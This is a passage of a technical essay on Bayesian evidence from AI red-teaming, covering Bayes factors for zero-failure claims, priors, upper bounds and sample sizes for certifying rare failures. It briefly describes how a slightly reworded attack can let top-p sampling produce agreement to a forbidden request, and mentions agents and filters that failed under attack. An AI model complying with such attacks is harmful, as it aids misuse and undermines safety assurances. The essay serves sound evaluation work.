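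Jeffreys answered that nobody had specified the best-fitting value in advance. H1 allowed a range of values, so picking the best one afterwards requires a correction, which averaging over the range provides. Wagenmakers and Ly illustrate this by adapting an example from I. J. Good. A bag holds ten balls, and 51% of 19,000 draws with replacement are white. The p-value for the hypothesis that five balls are white is about 0.006. But the closest alternative is six white balls, and with six, about 60% of draws should be white, so the data strongly favour five.

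M. S. Bartlett found the second problem in the same year as Lindley's paper. Lindley had left out the length of the interval over which the prior under H1 is spread, and the Bayes factor for H0 is proportional to this length. Doubling it doubles the evidence for H0 with no change in the data. If it grows without limit, the Bayes factor favors H0 whatever the data are. Robert treats this as the more important lesson, since it rules out "improper" priors, whose total probability is infinite, when testing an exact value. He is less troubled that the Bayes factor grows with the sample size n when the test statistic z is fixed, because z doesn't stay fixed in practice. If H0 is false, z grows too, and the Bayes factor eventually turns against H0.

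A clean record differs from the standard example because the best-fitting failure rate is 0, the value H0 specifies. The part of the Bayes factor that measures fit is therefore exactly 1, and so is the p-value. The two methods don't conflict, since neither gives evidence against H0. The entire factor of 301 is the penalty on H1 for spreading its prior probability over a range of failure rates.

The null also lies at the edge of the range, because rates cannot be negative. The rates that fit a clean record well lie between zero and about 1/n, whereas the well-fitting values in the standard example extend about 1/√n on either side of the estimate. An alternative with a finite, positive density at zero therefore gives a Bayes factor that grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

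Bartlett's problem takes a different form here. A rate cannot exceed 1, which limits how wide an alternative can be on the ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale, an alternative can extend downwards without limit, but widening it this way weakens the support for H0 instead of strengthening it. For 300 clean trials, a log-uniform alternative that starts at one in a thousand gives a factor of 7.6 in favour of H0. Starting it at one in a million gives 1.8, and at one in a trillion, 1.3. With no lower limit, the alternative is improper. A diffuse alternative can therefore produce strong or very weak support for H0, depending on the scale on which it is diffuse.

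A case from particle physics shows how far a diffuse alternative can mislead. As Cousins describes, the standard theory predicts that a few in every billion decays of a particle called the B_s produce two muons. Experimenters looking for this decay took a rate of exactly zero as their null hypothesis, although hardly anyone believed it. If an early experiment had watched a million B_s decays and seen none that produced two muons, a uniform alternative would have given a Bayes factor of 1,000,001 in favour of zero, while an alternative of three in a billion would have given 1.003. In 2013 two experiments announced that they had observed the decay.

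### Default alternatives

Analysts who choose their own alternative can get almost any Bayes factor above 1 from a clean record. One response is to fix the alternative by a published convention, which removes that freedom and makes results comparable. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes a common version, taken from a textbook by John Kruschke, which tests an exact rate against the uniform alternative. On the conventional scale the paper cites, a factor above 3 is "substantial" evidence for the null, and a null of zero reaches that level after three clean trials.

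For problems with normal errors, Jeffreys set the prior's width equal to the uncertainty of one observation, because nothing else in the problem supplied a scale. Later statisticians developed the idea into the "unit-information" prior, which carries as much information as a single data point. Cousins finds it puzzling that a measuring instrument should determine which values are plausible, and notes that the number of observations is often unclear. The same problem arises in red-teaming, where one observation could be a response, a prompt or a campaign.

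Bartlett suggested letting the alternative narrow as the sample grows, and the statistician David Cox defended this by arguing that people usually test a value only when the serious alternatives are close to it. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) also arrives at a Bayes factor that does not depend on sample size. For n trials without a failure, the equivalent alternative is Beta(1, n), which gives a Bayes factor of 2 for every n. Three hundred clean trials would support the zero-failure claim as strongly as three million, which is hard to accept.

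Ormerod and colleagues propose "cake priors", very diffuse priors whose widths are linked across the two hypotheses so that the troublesome constants cancel. Their formula would give √300, or about 17, for a record that fits H0 perfectly. But their theory covers regular models, and the usual regularity conditions fail when the best-fitting value is at the edge of the range.

These defaults differ far more in the Bayes factors they give than in their estimates of the failure rate. If the system can fail at all, the uniform alternative puts the chance of a failure on the next trial at 1 in 302 after 300 clean trials, and Beta(1/2, 1/2) puts it at 1 in 602. The estimates differ by a factor of two, while the Bayes factors, 301 and 31, differ by a factor of ten. After 30,000 clean trials, the estimates still differ by a factor of two, but the Bayes factors differ by a factor of 98. Choosing a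 default by convention gives no reason to believe its Bayes factor over one a hundredth of its size.

### Alternatives drawn from earlier evidence

Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) argue in *Replication of "null results"* that people who know the subject should choose the alternative before anyone collects the data. A Bayes factor compares H0 with one particular alternative, so that alternative should be something a knowledgeable person might believe. Robert adds that an analyst who rejects H0 has to go on working with H1, so H1 needs to be realistic.

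A red team could base its alternative on results for earlier systems or earlier attacks. The table below uses three failure rates from the first section. For each rate, H1 is the Beta(1, b) distribution with that mean.

| Earlier result | Expected failure rate | b | BF01 for 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks | 0.05% | 1,999 | 1.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding test without added safeguards | 0.56% | 178 | 2.7 |
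| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | 3.77% | 25.5 | 12.8 |

None of these Bayes factors comes near 301. The better the earlier system performed, the less the new clean record supports the zero-failure claim. A system that fails once in 2,000 attempts would probably pass 300 trials without a failure, so a clean record of that length does little to distinguish it from a system that never fails.

Ormerod and colleagues list the usual complaints that informed priors are subjective, are impractical when a model has many parameters, and may outweigh the new data. Impracticality is a minor concern here because the model has only one parameter. Subjectivity is a greater concern because the choice between direct and indirect attacks changes the Bayes factor elevenfold, and two honest experts could disagree about which attack the new test resembles. Earlier results also provide little information about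 rates too low for the earlier tests to have detected, which are the rates that matter most to the answer.

Committing to the alternative in advance prevents a critic from narrowing it after seeing the data. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that a critic can always call the alternative too wide after a near-zero result, and that if this were allowed, no data could ever support H0. Their objection is fair against someone who switches from the uniform alternative to Beta(1, 1000) only after seeing 300 clean trials, but not against someone who said beforehand that a 50% failure rate was absurd.

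Even supporters of informed priors often use default ones. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed 15 null results from cancer biology and their replications. The replication project had counted 11 as successes because neither the original study nor the replication found a statistically significant effect. Pawel and colleagues used a unit-information prior, required a Bayes factor above 3 in both studies, and found only one success. Most of the others were too small to provide much evidence for or against an effect.

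### Reporting a range

An analyst can report Bayes factors for several alternatives instead of defending one. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, do this for process tracing, in which political scientists weigh documents and interviews to explain a single case. Their working hypothesis is that more than half of the potential evidence favours one explanation, and the rival is that at most half does. They calculate one Bayes factor that averages evenly over the values each hypothesis allows, and a worst-case one that gives the rival its best-fitting value. They accept the working hypothesis only if the first is at least 20 and the second is more than 1. In their example, nine of twelve observations favour the working hypothesis, and the Bayes factors are about 20.7 and 2.7, so the hypothesis narrowly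 passes.

For 0 failures in 300 trials, the corresponding Bayes factors range from 301 down to 1. The zero-failure claim would fail this standard however many failure-free trials were run, because the alternatives include rates arbitrarily close to zero, which keep the lowest Bayes factor from rising above 1. In the political example, by contrast, the best-fitting share is three quarters, well outside the range the rival hypothesis allows. Excluding rates below some floor would raise the lowest Bayes factor, but the claim under test would then cover an interval of rates instead of zero alone.

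A range from 1 to 301 is accurate but not very useful. Readers learn more from seeing which alternatives would produce a given Bayes factor. Within the Beta(1, b) family, 300 clean trials give a factor of at least 20 only if b is below about 16, which corresponds to a mean failure rate of at least 6% under H1. A factor of at least 3 requires a mean of at least 0.66%. Readers can compare these figures with the failure rate they would expect from a system that does sometimes fail.

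### Whether a Bayes factor can establish an exact value

Smithson (2019), in *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?*, argues that they cannot, because the better of two hypotheses may still fit the data badly. Suppose that 524 of 985 trials have a certain outcome. The data favour a rate of exactly one half over the uniform alternative by 3.3 to 1, but they favour every specific rate between about 0.511 and 0.553 over one half by more than 3 to 1. Such a conflict can arise even when the null is true. In Smithson's example with 5,000 normally distributed observations, there is then about a one in eight chance that the data support the null against a vague alternative but count against it when it is compared with specific ones.

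Smithson's objection, as stated, does not apply to a clean record, since no specific failure rate fits better than zero. A weaker version still applies because some specific rates fit almost equally well. *Bayesian Inference* (2010) raises the point by asking how often anyone can distinguish 0 from 0.0001. Three hundred clean trials favour 0 over 0.0001 by only 1.03 to 1, and a factor of 20 would take about 30,000 trials. The factor of 301 against the uniform alternative does not help distinguish 0 from 0.0001.

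*Bayesian Inference* nonetheless accepts that analysts have to test exact values, and argues that the decision to test one is itself information that the value might be true. Robert similarly says that the tested value is special because it came from a theory before the data arrived. This is a good defence in genetics or physics, where theories do predict exact values, but a poor one for a red team that tests a failure rate of zero only because the developer wants to announce it.

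## Whether a failure rate can be exactly zero

Trials without a failure can raise the probability of the zero-failure claim only if that probability was above zero before the trials. The team therefore needs a prior with a point mass at θ = 0, and a reason for that point mass that does not come from the trials.

### Why a law might deserve a prior probability

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows how much a team can still learn without a point mass at θ = 0. Under the uniform prior, the probability that θ is below some small number ε after n clean trials is 1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1). After 300 clean trials, the probability is 95% that θ is below 1% and 26% that it is below 0.1%. More clean trials push this probability towards 1 for any ε above zero, but the probability that θ is exactly 0 stays at 0 under this or any other continuous prior. Zabell argues for a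 point mass because leaving it out amounts to certainty that the law is false, even though the omission looks neutral.

Jeffreys wrote that the low confidence Laplace's rule allows "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's", as Wagenmakers and colleagues report. De Morgan had earlier suggested that people are more confident than the rule allows because long experience has taught them that uniform laws govern many phenomena. Even the first instance of a new regularity can therefore carry a lot of weight.

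*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) traces how Jeffreys chose the prior probability of a general law. For a population of N items, he assigned probability k to all of them having a property and the same probability to none of them having it. He considered a k of 1/2 too large because it leaves no probability for mixed populations, and he thought 1/4 reasonable but slightly low. He proposed 1/4 + 1/(N + 1), reasoning that a population may be uniform because of a general rule or by chance. The 2008 commentary finds this discussion not entirely convincing, which seems right.

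The choice matters enormously. For the list of 10,000 prompts from the second section, with 300 tested and no failures found, Broad's assumptions gave a 3% probability that the whole list is safe. With Jeffreys's k = 1/4, the odds that it is safe are

(n + 1)/(N − n) × k/(1 − 2k) × (N − 1) = 301/9,700 × 1/2 × 9,999 ≈ 155 to 1,

or 99.4%.

A team can also refuse to use a point mass and accept the consequences. Zabell calls this "stonewalling". De Morgan took this position in 1838, when he denied that any finite experience could make it probable that the future will always match the past. A red team that agrees with him can still say that the rate is probably below 1%, and most users need nothing stronger. Hutter considers this position not unreasonable but prefers a point mass.

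Hutter argues that if zero deserves its own probability, so do 1/2 (a fair coin) and 1/6 (a fair die). He gives some probability to every rate that a computer program can calculate, with more for those that a shorter program can produce. Zero gets a high probability under this scheme because it is such a simple number. But a trained network's failure rate depends on billions of learned values, and nobody has a reason to expect them to produce a simple number unless some mechanism forces it. Haldane could point to chromosomes as the mechanism in his case, and a red team needs a comparable one to justify giving zero its own probability.

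### Software that may contain no fault

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have looked for such a mechanism for decades. A program does the same thing each time it meets the same conditions, so a program with no faults will never fail, and its failure rate is exactly zero. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls such software "perfect", and "possibly perfect" while its assessors are still unsure. Rushby explains in *Reliability of Monitored Systems* that you might not believe a given program is perfect, but you might concede that it could be, and more checking makes this more likely.

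The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was a failure probability of at most one in a thousand per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Littlewood and Rushby think its simplicity might have supported a claim that it had no design faults, though a regulator would reasonably have wanted a probability that the claim was true.

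They define the probability of imperfection by considering all the programs that the same developers, using the same methods, might have written for the same job. It is the share of those programs that contain a fault. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for very simple, formally verified software, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such numbers.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, explain why assessors might consider a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose that a million cars each make 300 trips a year for ten years, or three billion trips in all. If a critical system fails on one trip in a billion, the chance that the fleet has no failures is only 5%. No feasible amount of testing could establish even that rate. But if the assessors are 90% sure that the software contains no relevant fault, the chance of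 no failure is at least 90%, however many trips the cars make.

Reaching 90% is difficult. Bertolino and Strigini accept it as plausible in two situations. The program may do something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines of very carefully checked code. Or the claim may cover only one kind of failure, such as deadlock (parts of a program waiting for each other forever), which a formal proof has excluded. Outside these cases, they consider even moderate trust in perfection very hard to obtain. They would like to estimate it from records of how many similar programs turned out to have no faults, but the industry wasn't collecting those records. Good development practice can't replace them. Povyakalo and Strigini note that its supporters expect it to make faults less likely, but that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions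 keeps the failure rate below a given threshold.

A large language model fits neither situation. If 100,000 lines of code written by people were too many to claim perfection for, a model with billions of learned values that nobody wrote is a much worse candidate. Every AI agent in the 2025 attack competition failed at least once, so anyone who used those agents as the reference class for a new one would give a failure rate of exactly zero very little prior probability.

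### A model that can write anything

For many language models there is a more direct objection. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_V)],

where sᵢ is the score of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a product of positive numbers is positive. If the program samples from this full distribution, the model can therefore produce any text within its length limit in response to any prompt. If some text of that length counts as a failure, θ is above zero and the zero-failure claim is false before testing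 starts.

Zabell's defence of the point mass doesn't help here, because it applies only to people who are not certain that the law is false, and in this case the arithmetic shows that the law is false.

The failure rate may be extremely small. A harmful answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is zero for practical purposes. But the opening words may be the only improbable part. If a model begins by agreeing to a forbidden request once in a million attempts, and then gives a harmful answer in half of those cases, it fails once in two million attempts, or about 500 times in a billion.

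The argument has two gaps. First, computers store numbers with limited precision, so an extremely small probability can round to exactly zero, and some sampling programs draw random numbers too coarsely ever to select a very improbable token. These zeros come from the implementation, and a change of hardware or software could remove them. Second, and more important, the argument assumes that some text counts as a failure. If "failure" means that an agent transfers money and the agent has no connection to a bank, nothing it writes can be a failure.

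### Settings and blocks that produce exact zeros

Many systems sample from only part of the model's distribution. Under top-p sampling, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level, say 95%, and gives all the others a probability of exactly zero. (Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.) Suppose a model would open its reply with a refusal 97% of the time and with agreement 1% of the time. The refusal alone passes the 95% level, so the model never opens with agreement. Now suppose an attacker slightly rewords the request and the figures become 90% and 6%. The program keeps both openings and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which raises the chance of agreement from exactly zero to 6.25%.

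Truncation therefore makes a failure rate of exactly zero quite believable for a single prompt, if it rules out every harmful reply, including those that begin with a refusal and then comply. It gives much less reason to expect a rate of zero across many prompts.

Under deterministic decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has one possible response and a failure rate of either 0 or 1. The team learns no more from running one prompt 300 times than from running it once. In practice, tiny rounding differences on shared servers can still change which token is picked when two are nearly tied. For a population of prompts, θ is the share that fail, weighted by how often each prompt comes up, so θ is positive if even one prompt that someone might use fails.

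A hard-coded block is the strongest candidate for a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose an agent can send email only through a program that rejects any address not on an approved list. Whatever the model writes, no email goes to an unlisted address unless the program has a fault. This closely resembles Bertolino and Strigini's sensor and threshold, and people can check it in the same way. Littlewood and Rushby recommend a similar design for aircraft, in which a simple monitor raises an alarm when a complex system misbehaves, so the claim of perfection covers only the monitor.

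Such a zero covers only the rule that the block enforces. An agent that cannot email a stranger might still paste the same private file into a web form. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the word "correct" for a related reason. Software can be correct by its written requirements and still cause the accident that the requirements should have prevented. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also limit perfection to a specific operating environment.

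Not every safeguard counts as a block in this sense. A filter that uses another neural network to judge whether content looks suspicious has its own error rate. For example, Anthropic's auto mode did not stop every attack on Opus 4.8.

### Two bags of counters

Broad (1944), in *Hr. von Wright on the Logic of Induction (III.)*, contrasted two bags of counters. The first, whatever its size, contains only white counters. The second contains an enormous number of counters, a very few of which are not white. "All drawings will be white" is true of the first bag because of what is in it. It is false of the second, even though someone might draw only white counters from it for a lifetime. An agent behind a sound hard-coded block resembles the first bag, and a model that samples from its full distribution resembles the second.

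If m of the n counters in a bag are not white, and the person drawing puts each counter back, the chance that N draws are all white is (1 − m/n)^N. For a fixed bag, this chance falls towards zero as N grows. Broad pointed out that it need not fall to zero if the bag grows too. If N is always c times n, the chance approaches e^(−cm) as n grows. With three non-white counters and a tenth as many draws as counters, it is about 74%, whether the bag holds a million counters or a trillion.

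Broad was siding with the philosopher G. H. von Wright against John Maynard Keynes. Keynes had shown that favourable instances bring a law's probability towards 1 if the law starts with a nonzero probability and if a false law would eventually meet a counterexample. The growing bag violates the second condition. A point mass alone therefore doesn't guarantee that testing will settle the question, because the testing also has to keep pace with the number of things that could go wrong.

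An AI system with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. This population is finite, but nobody will ever test a noticeable share of it.

If a system uses strictly deterministic decoding and will only ever receive the 10,000 prompts on a fixed list, the team can run them all once. If none fails and the scoring is correct, θ is exactly zero for that list, and this conclusion doesn't require a prior. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, say that only exhaustive testing can prove the absence of faults, and here the testing is exhaustive. Running each prompt once would not be exhaustive if the system sampled its responses, because a prompt that passed once could fail the next time.

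When the team has run only 300 of the 10,000 prompts, the prior matters again, and the choice between 3% and 99.4% depends on what the prompts have in common. If one simple block covers the whole list, Jeffreys's "general rule" is a fair description, and a large k makes sense. If the prompts cover unrelated subjects and the system's good behaviour on each depends on separate things it learned in training, there is no such rule.

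### Forecasting a million uses

Suppose a developer releases the system to the public after 300 clean trials, and public use resembles the trials. What is the chance that the next million uses produce no failure?

Under the uniform prior alone, it is 301/1,000,301, or about 0.0003. With even prior odds on a rate of exactly zero, the system may get through for either of two reasons, as in Bertolino and Strigini's formula:

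P(no failure) = P(θ = 0) + P(θ > 0) × P(no failure if θ > 0)
= 301/302 + 1/302 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.997.

A failure is almost certain under one forecast and very unlikely under the other. Both forecasts use the same 300 trials, the same formula for the probability of a clean record and the same uniform distribution over the rates above zero. They differ only in the prior probability of θ = 0.

The data cannot settle the disagreement because 300 trials provide little evidence for distinguishing a very low failure rate from zero. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass all 300 trials 99.7% of the time, but it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million uses without a failure. The forecast therefore depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to such a low rate and to zero before the trials.

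Even odds are not necessary for an optimistic forecast. Against the uniform alternative, a prior probability of about one in 300 on exactly zero is enough to make a clean million as likely as not, and one in ten raises the chance to 97%. The form of the alternative matters too. Here are the forecasts for the four alternatives from the previous section:

| Distribution over rates above zero | Chance of no failure in a million uses, no point mass | The same, with a prior probability of 1/2 on θ = 0 |
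|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.017 | 0.97 |
| Log-uniform, from one in a million to 1 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Beta(1, 1000) | 0.0013 | 0.57 |

In every row, the point mass makes a very unlikely outcome more likely than not. For the last two alternatives, most of the forecast comes from the forecaster's prior probability of 1/2, which the trials hardly changed.

The figures in the right-hand column also stay almost the same over longer periods. Against the uniform alternative, the chance of no failure in a billion uses is still 0.997, because a system that cannot fail will not fail however long it is used. This is reasonable for the email block. Suppose the model tries to send a forbidden email on one use in a thousand, and the block has a 1% chance of containing a fault. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the two numbers can be multiplied in such a case. Two ordinary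 failure rates generally cannot be, because two imperfect systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases. The chance of a failure on any one use is then at most one in 100,000. (Littlewood and Rushby would add an allowance for causes that defeat both parts at once.) A system known to fail at exactly that rate would almost certainly fail within a million uses, whereas the system with the block has at least a 99% chance of never failing.

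For a model that samples from its full distribution, a forecast that never declines is wrong, because it wrongly places the point mass at a failure rate of zero. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor choose the lowest failure rate the system could have. This can be zero for software that may be free of faults, or a very small positive number, such as the best rate that current technology can achieve. If a forecaster moves the prior probability of 1/2 from zero to a rate of one in a million and leaves the rest uniform, the predicted chance of a million trials without a failure falls from 0.997 to 0.37. If the forecaster moves it to one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.00005. The 300 clean trials are almost equally probable under failure rates of zero, one in a million and one in 100,000.

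## Telling zero from a very small rate

A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If it does, the Bayes factor in favour of a rate of exactly zero, against the uniform alternative, is 301. A team that began with even odds would then assign a probability of 99.7% to the false claim that the system never fails.

Longer tests can make the error worse before they correct it. If a system fails once in 1,000 trials, its first failure comes on trial 1,000 on average. Every clean trial before then raises the Bayes factor, which reaches 1,000 on average before the failure sends it to 0. For a system that fails once in a million trials, the average peak is a million.

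The arithmetic behind the 301 is correct, but the uniform alternative puts only 0.1% of its probability on rates of 0.001 or less.

### An upper bound on the rate

A clean record is much better at showing how high the failure rate could be. The usual method finds the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, and rules out every rate above it. Setting (1 − θ)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for θ gives

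upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 0.99% for 300 trials. There is also a shortcut. When θ is small, (1 − θ)^n is close to e^(−nθ), and e^(−3) is very nearly 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and for 300 trials it gives 1%.

In *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (1983), James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues restated it for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because surgeons taking up endoscopic operations were claiming no deaths or even no complications.

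The 95% describes the method, in that a system with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. To say that θ has a 95% probability of being below some value, the team needs a prior. A uniform prior hardly changes the bound. It becomes about 3/(n + 1), as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, and for 300 trials it is again 0.99%.

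The choice of prior changes the bound much less than it changes the Bayes factor. Under the four alternatives from the third section, the 95% bound ranges from 0.23% to 0.99% if the system can fail at all. The Bayes factor for a rate of exactly zero ranges from 1.3 to 301.

The bound can still mislead people who treat it as an estimate. Winkler and colleagues revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which a long-used contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues then use a prior with the old agent's risk as its mean and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. The bound falls to 0.11%, and the chance that the next patient has a reaction is 0.022%.

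They also show that a high estimate of an error rate can be less cautious than a low one. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate is at its rule-of-three bound, 3 in 13,000, her chance of having the disorder is less than 2%. With their own estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it is 5.3%. Similarly, a red team that assumes the highest false-alarm rate its judge's record allows will be too quick to dismiss a flagged output.

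A bound applies only to trials like those in the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, reports that its evaluator produced no false positives on 20 components. It gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, below a tolerance of 20% set in advance, but does not guarantee this limit for kinds of component the test did not include. Dividing the same data into 54 smaller units lowers the limit to 5.4%, but that figure is too low if units from the same component tend to agree.

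Kaur shows mathematically that a bound on the failure rate in testing puts no bound on the rate in use without some assumption connecting the two populations of prompts. If the system fails only on prompts that the test almost never draws but users send constantly, the test will probably be clean however high the failure rate is in use. Kaur also compared the wording of two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of textual similarity, the harmful prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and the harmful prompts may be much more similar to what attackers send.

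### Replacing zero with a range

Since 300 trials cannot distinguish zero from a very small rate, the team might test the hypothesis that θ is at most 0.001, which covers both, against the rival that θ is above 0.001. *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses* (Morey and Rouder, 2011) developed Bayes factors for claims of this kind in psychology. A claim about a range needs no point mass, because any ordinary continuous prior already gives the range some probability.

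Under the uniform prior, the probability that θ is at most 0.001 is 0.001 before the trials and, by the formula in the previous section, 1 − 0.999^301 = 0.260 after 300 clean ones. The prior odds are therefore 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999, and the posterior odds are 0.260/0.740, or 0.351 to 1. The Bayes factor is the second divided by the first:

BF = 0.351 × 999 ≈ 351.

The trials have multiplied the claim's odds by 351, but it is still probably false because the uniform prior gave it so little probability to begin with. Someone who started at even odds, and kept the same uniform spread within each range, would now be 99.7% sure of the claim.

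We can get the same 351 by averaging the probability of a clean record over each range. The averages are

θ at most 0.001: (1 − 0.999^301)/(301 × 0.001) = 0.864

θ above 0.001: 0.999^301/(301 × 0.999) = 0.00246

and 0.864/0.00246 is 351. The first average also gives the comparison that matters most for the zero-failure claim. A rate of exactly zero gives a clean record probability 1, so the data favour it over a uniform spread from 0 to 0.001 by

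1/0.864 = 1.16.

Multiplying the two factors gives 406, the Bayes factor for a rate of exactly zero against rates above 0.001. Nearly all of that evidence favors low rates over high ones. The factor favoring zero over low nonzero rates is only 1.16.

A team can compare all three possibilities at once. Suppose it gives a third of its prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, a third to a uniform spread up to 0.001, and a third to a uniform spread above that. After 300 clean trials, the posterior probabilities are 53.6%, 46.3% and 0.13%. The trials nearly rule out the high rates but barely help distinguish zero from a nonzero rate up to 0.001.

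The choice of 0.001 as the limit matters, so here are the same calculations for three limits:

| Limit on θ | Bayes factor for "θ is at most the limit" | Its posterior probability, uniform prior | Bayes factor for exactly zero against a uniform spread up to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,940 | 95% | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 351 | 26% | 1.16 |
| 0.0001 | 306 | 3% | 1.02 |

As the limit shrinks towards zero, the Bayes factor for the range approaches 301, the value for the sharp null, while the range's posterior probability approaches zero. Readers can't infer this low probability from the Bayes factor alone.

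Some Bayesians use only the posterior, not the Bayes factor. They define a "region of practical equivalence", a range of values too close to the null to matter, and check whether it contains almost all of the posterior probability. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (2019) examines how this method relates to the Bayes factor. With 300 clean trials and a region from 0 to 0.001, the Bayes factor is above 100, which counts as "extreme" evidence on a conventional scale, but only 26% of the posterior lies in the region. Under the uniform prior, the team would need 2,994 clean trials to bring that to 95%.

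For a release decision, the posterior is more useful than a test of the sharp null, provided that someone has thought about the prior. Under the posterior, a failure rate of one in a billion also counts as a success, which is sensible, even though it would refute the sharp null that the rate is exactly zero.

### Comparing two small rates

Kaur works out how much a clean record can say about two small rates in general. One hypothesis is that the system has an elevated failure rate p, and the other is that it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is between 0 and 1. Kaur usually sets r to 0.5, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. Inverted to match BF01, Kaur's ratio is

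BF01 = [(1 − rp)/(1 − p)]^n ≈ e^(n(p − rp)).

When two failure rates are both small, how strongly a run of clean trials favours the lower one depends almost entirely on the difference between them, even if the lower rate is zero. Three hundred clean trials favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of 1.16, and they favour 0 over 0.05% by the same factor.

To reach a Bayes factor of K, the team needs at least

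n = ln K / ln[(1 − rp)/(1 − p)] ≈ ln K / [p(1 − r)]

clean trials. Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5 are below, with the thresholds converted to BF01. The last row gives the number of trials that keeps "false certification", the chance that a system with the elevated rate passes every trial, below 5%.

| Target | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF01 of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
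| BF01 of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| BF01 of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Testing for a failure rate one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many trials. The running example has 300 trials, one more than the 5% standard requires for a rate of 1%. It gives a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%.

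Kaur then fixes the largest number of trials anyone could afford, N, and solves for the elevated rate. Below

p_min ≈ ln K / [N(1 − r)],

no affordable set of trials can produce the required evidence, even if every trial is clean. With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and a modest target of K = 2, the boundary is about 1.4 failures in 100,000 trials. Kaur does not say that any particular harm is this rare, and notes that the rates for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are contested and largely unmeasured. If a harm does fall below the boundary, Kaur's advice is to stop asking for bigger benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) and rely on other kinds of evidence.

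The boundary depends on the number of attempts. The attack competition described in the first section included 1.8 million attempts, and a benchmark of that size would have a boundary of about 8 in 10 million. But the formula requires independent attempts, which those hardly were, and an ordinary red team makes far fewer.

Whether p crosses the boundary also depends on the scoring rule. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers counts more outputs as failures, which raises p. If p then crosses the boundary, the team has strong evidence about borderline answers, which may or may not be the harm it was worried about. Rescoring a finished test cannot make the original record stronger evidence about the system.

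Comparing two positive rates also changes what a single failure means. One failure in 300 trials refutes the zero-failure claim outright. But it favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 2.3, because a system with a 1% rate would usually have failed more often. Kaur locates the rate at which a clean record and a record with one failure carry equally strong evidence, in opposite directions:

p ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)].

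For 300 trials and r = 0.5, a clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.23%. The clean record is stronger above that rate and the single failure is stronger below it. At very low rates, a single failure favours the elevated rate by a factor approaching 2, regardless of the number of trials, while a clean record provides almost no evidence.

### How much evidence a decision needs

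None of this says whether a Bayes factor of 4.5 is enough. Kaur derives the answer from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the posterior odds that the system is unsafe are no more than 1/L. In terms of BF01, the condition is

BF01 ≥ L × (prior odds that the system is unsafe).

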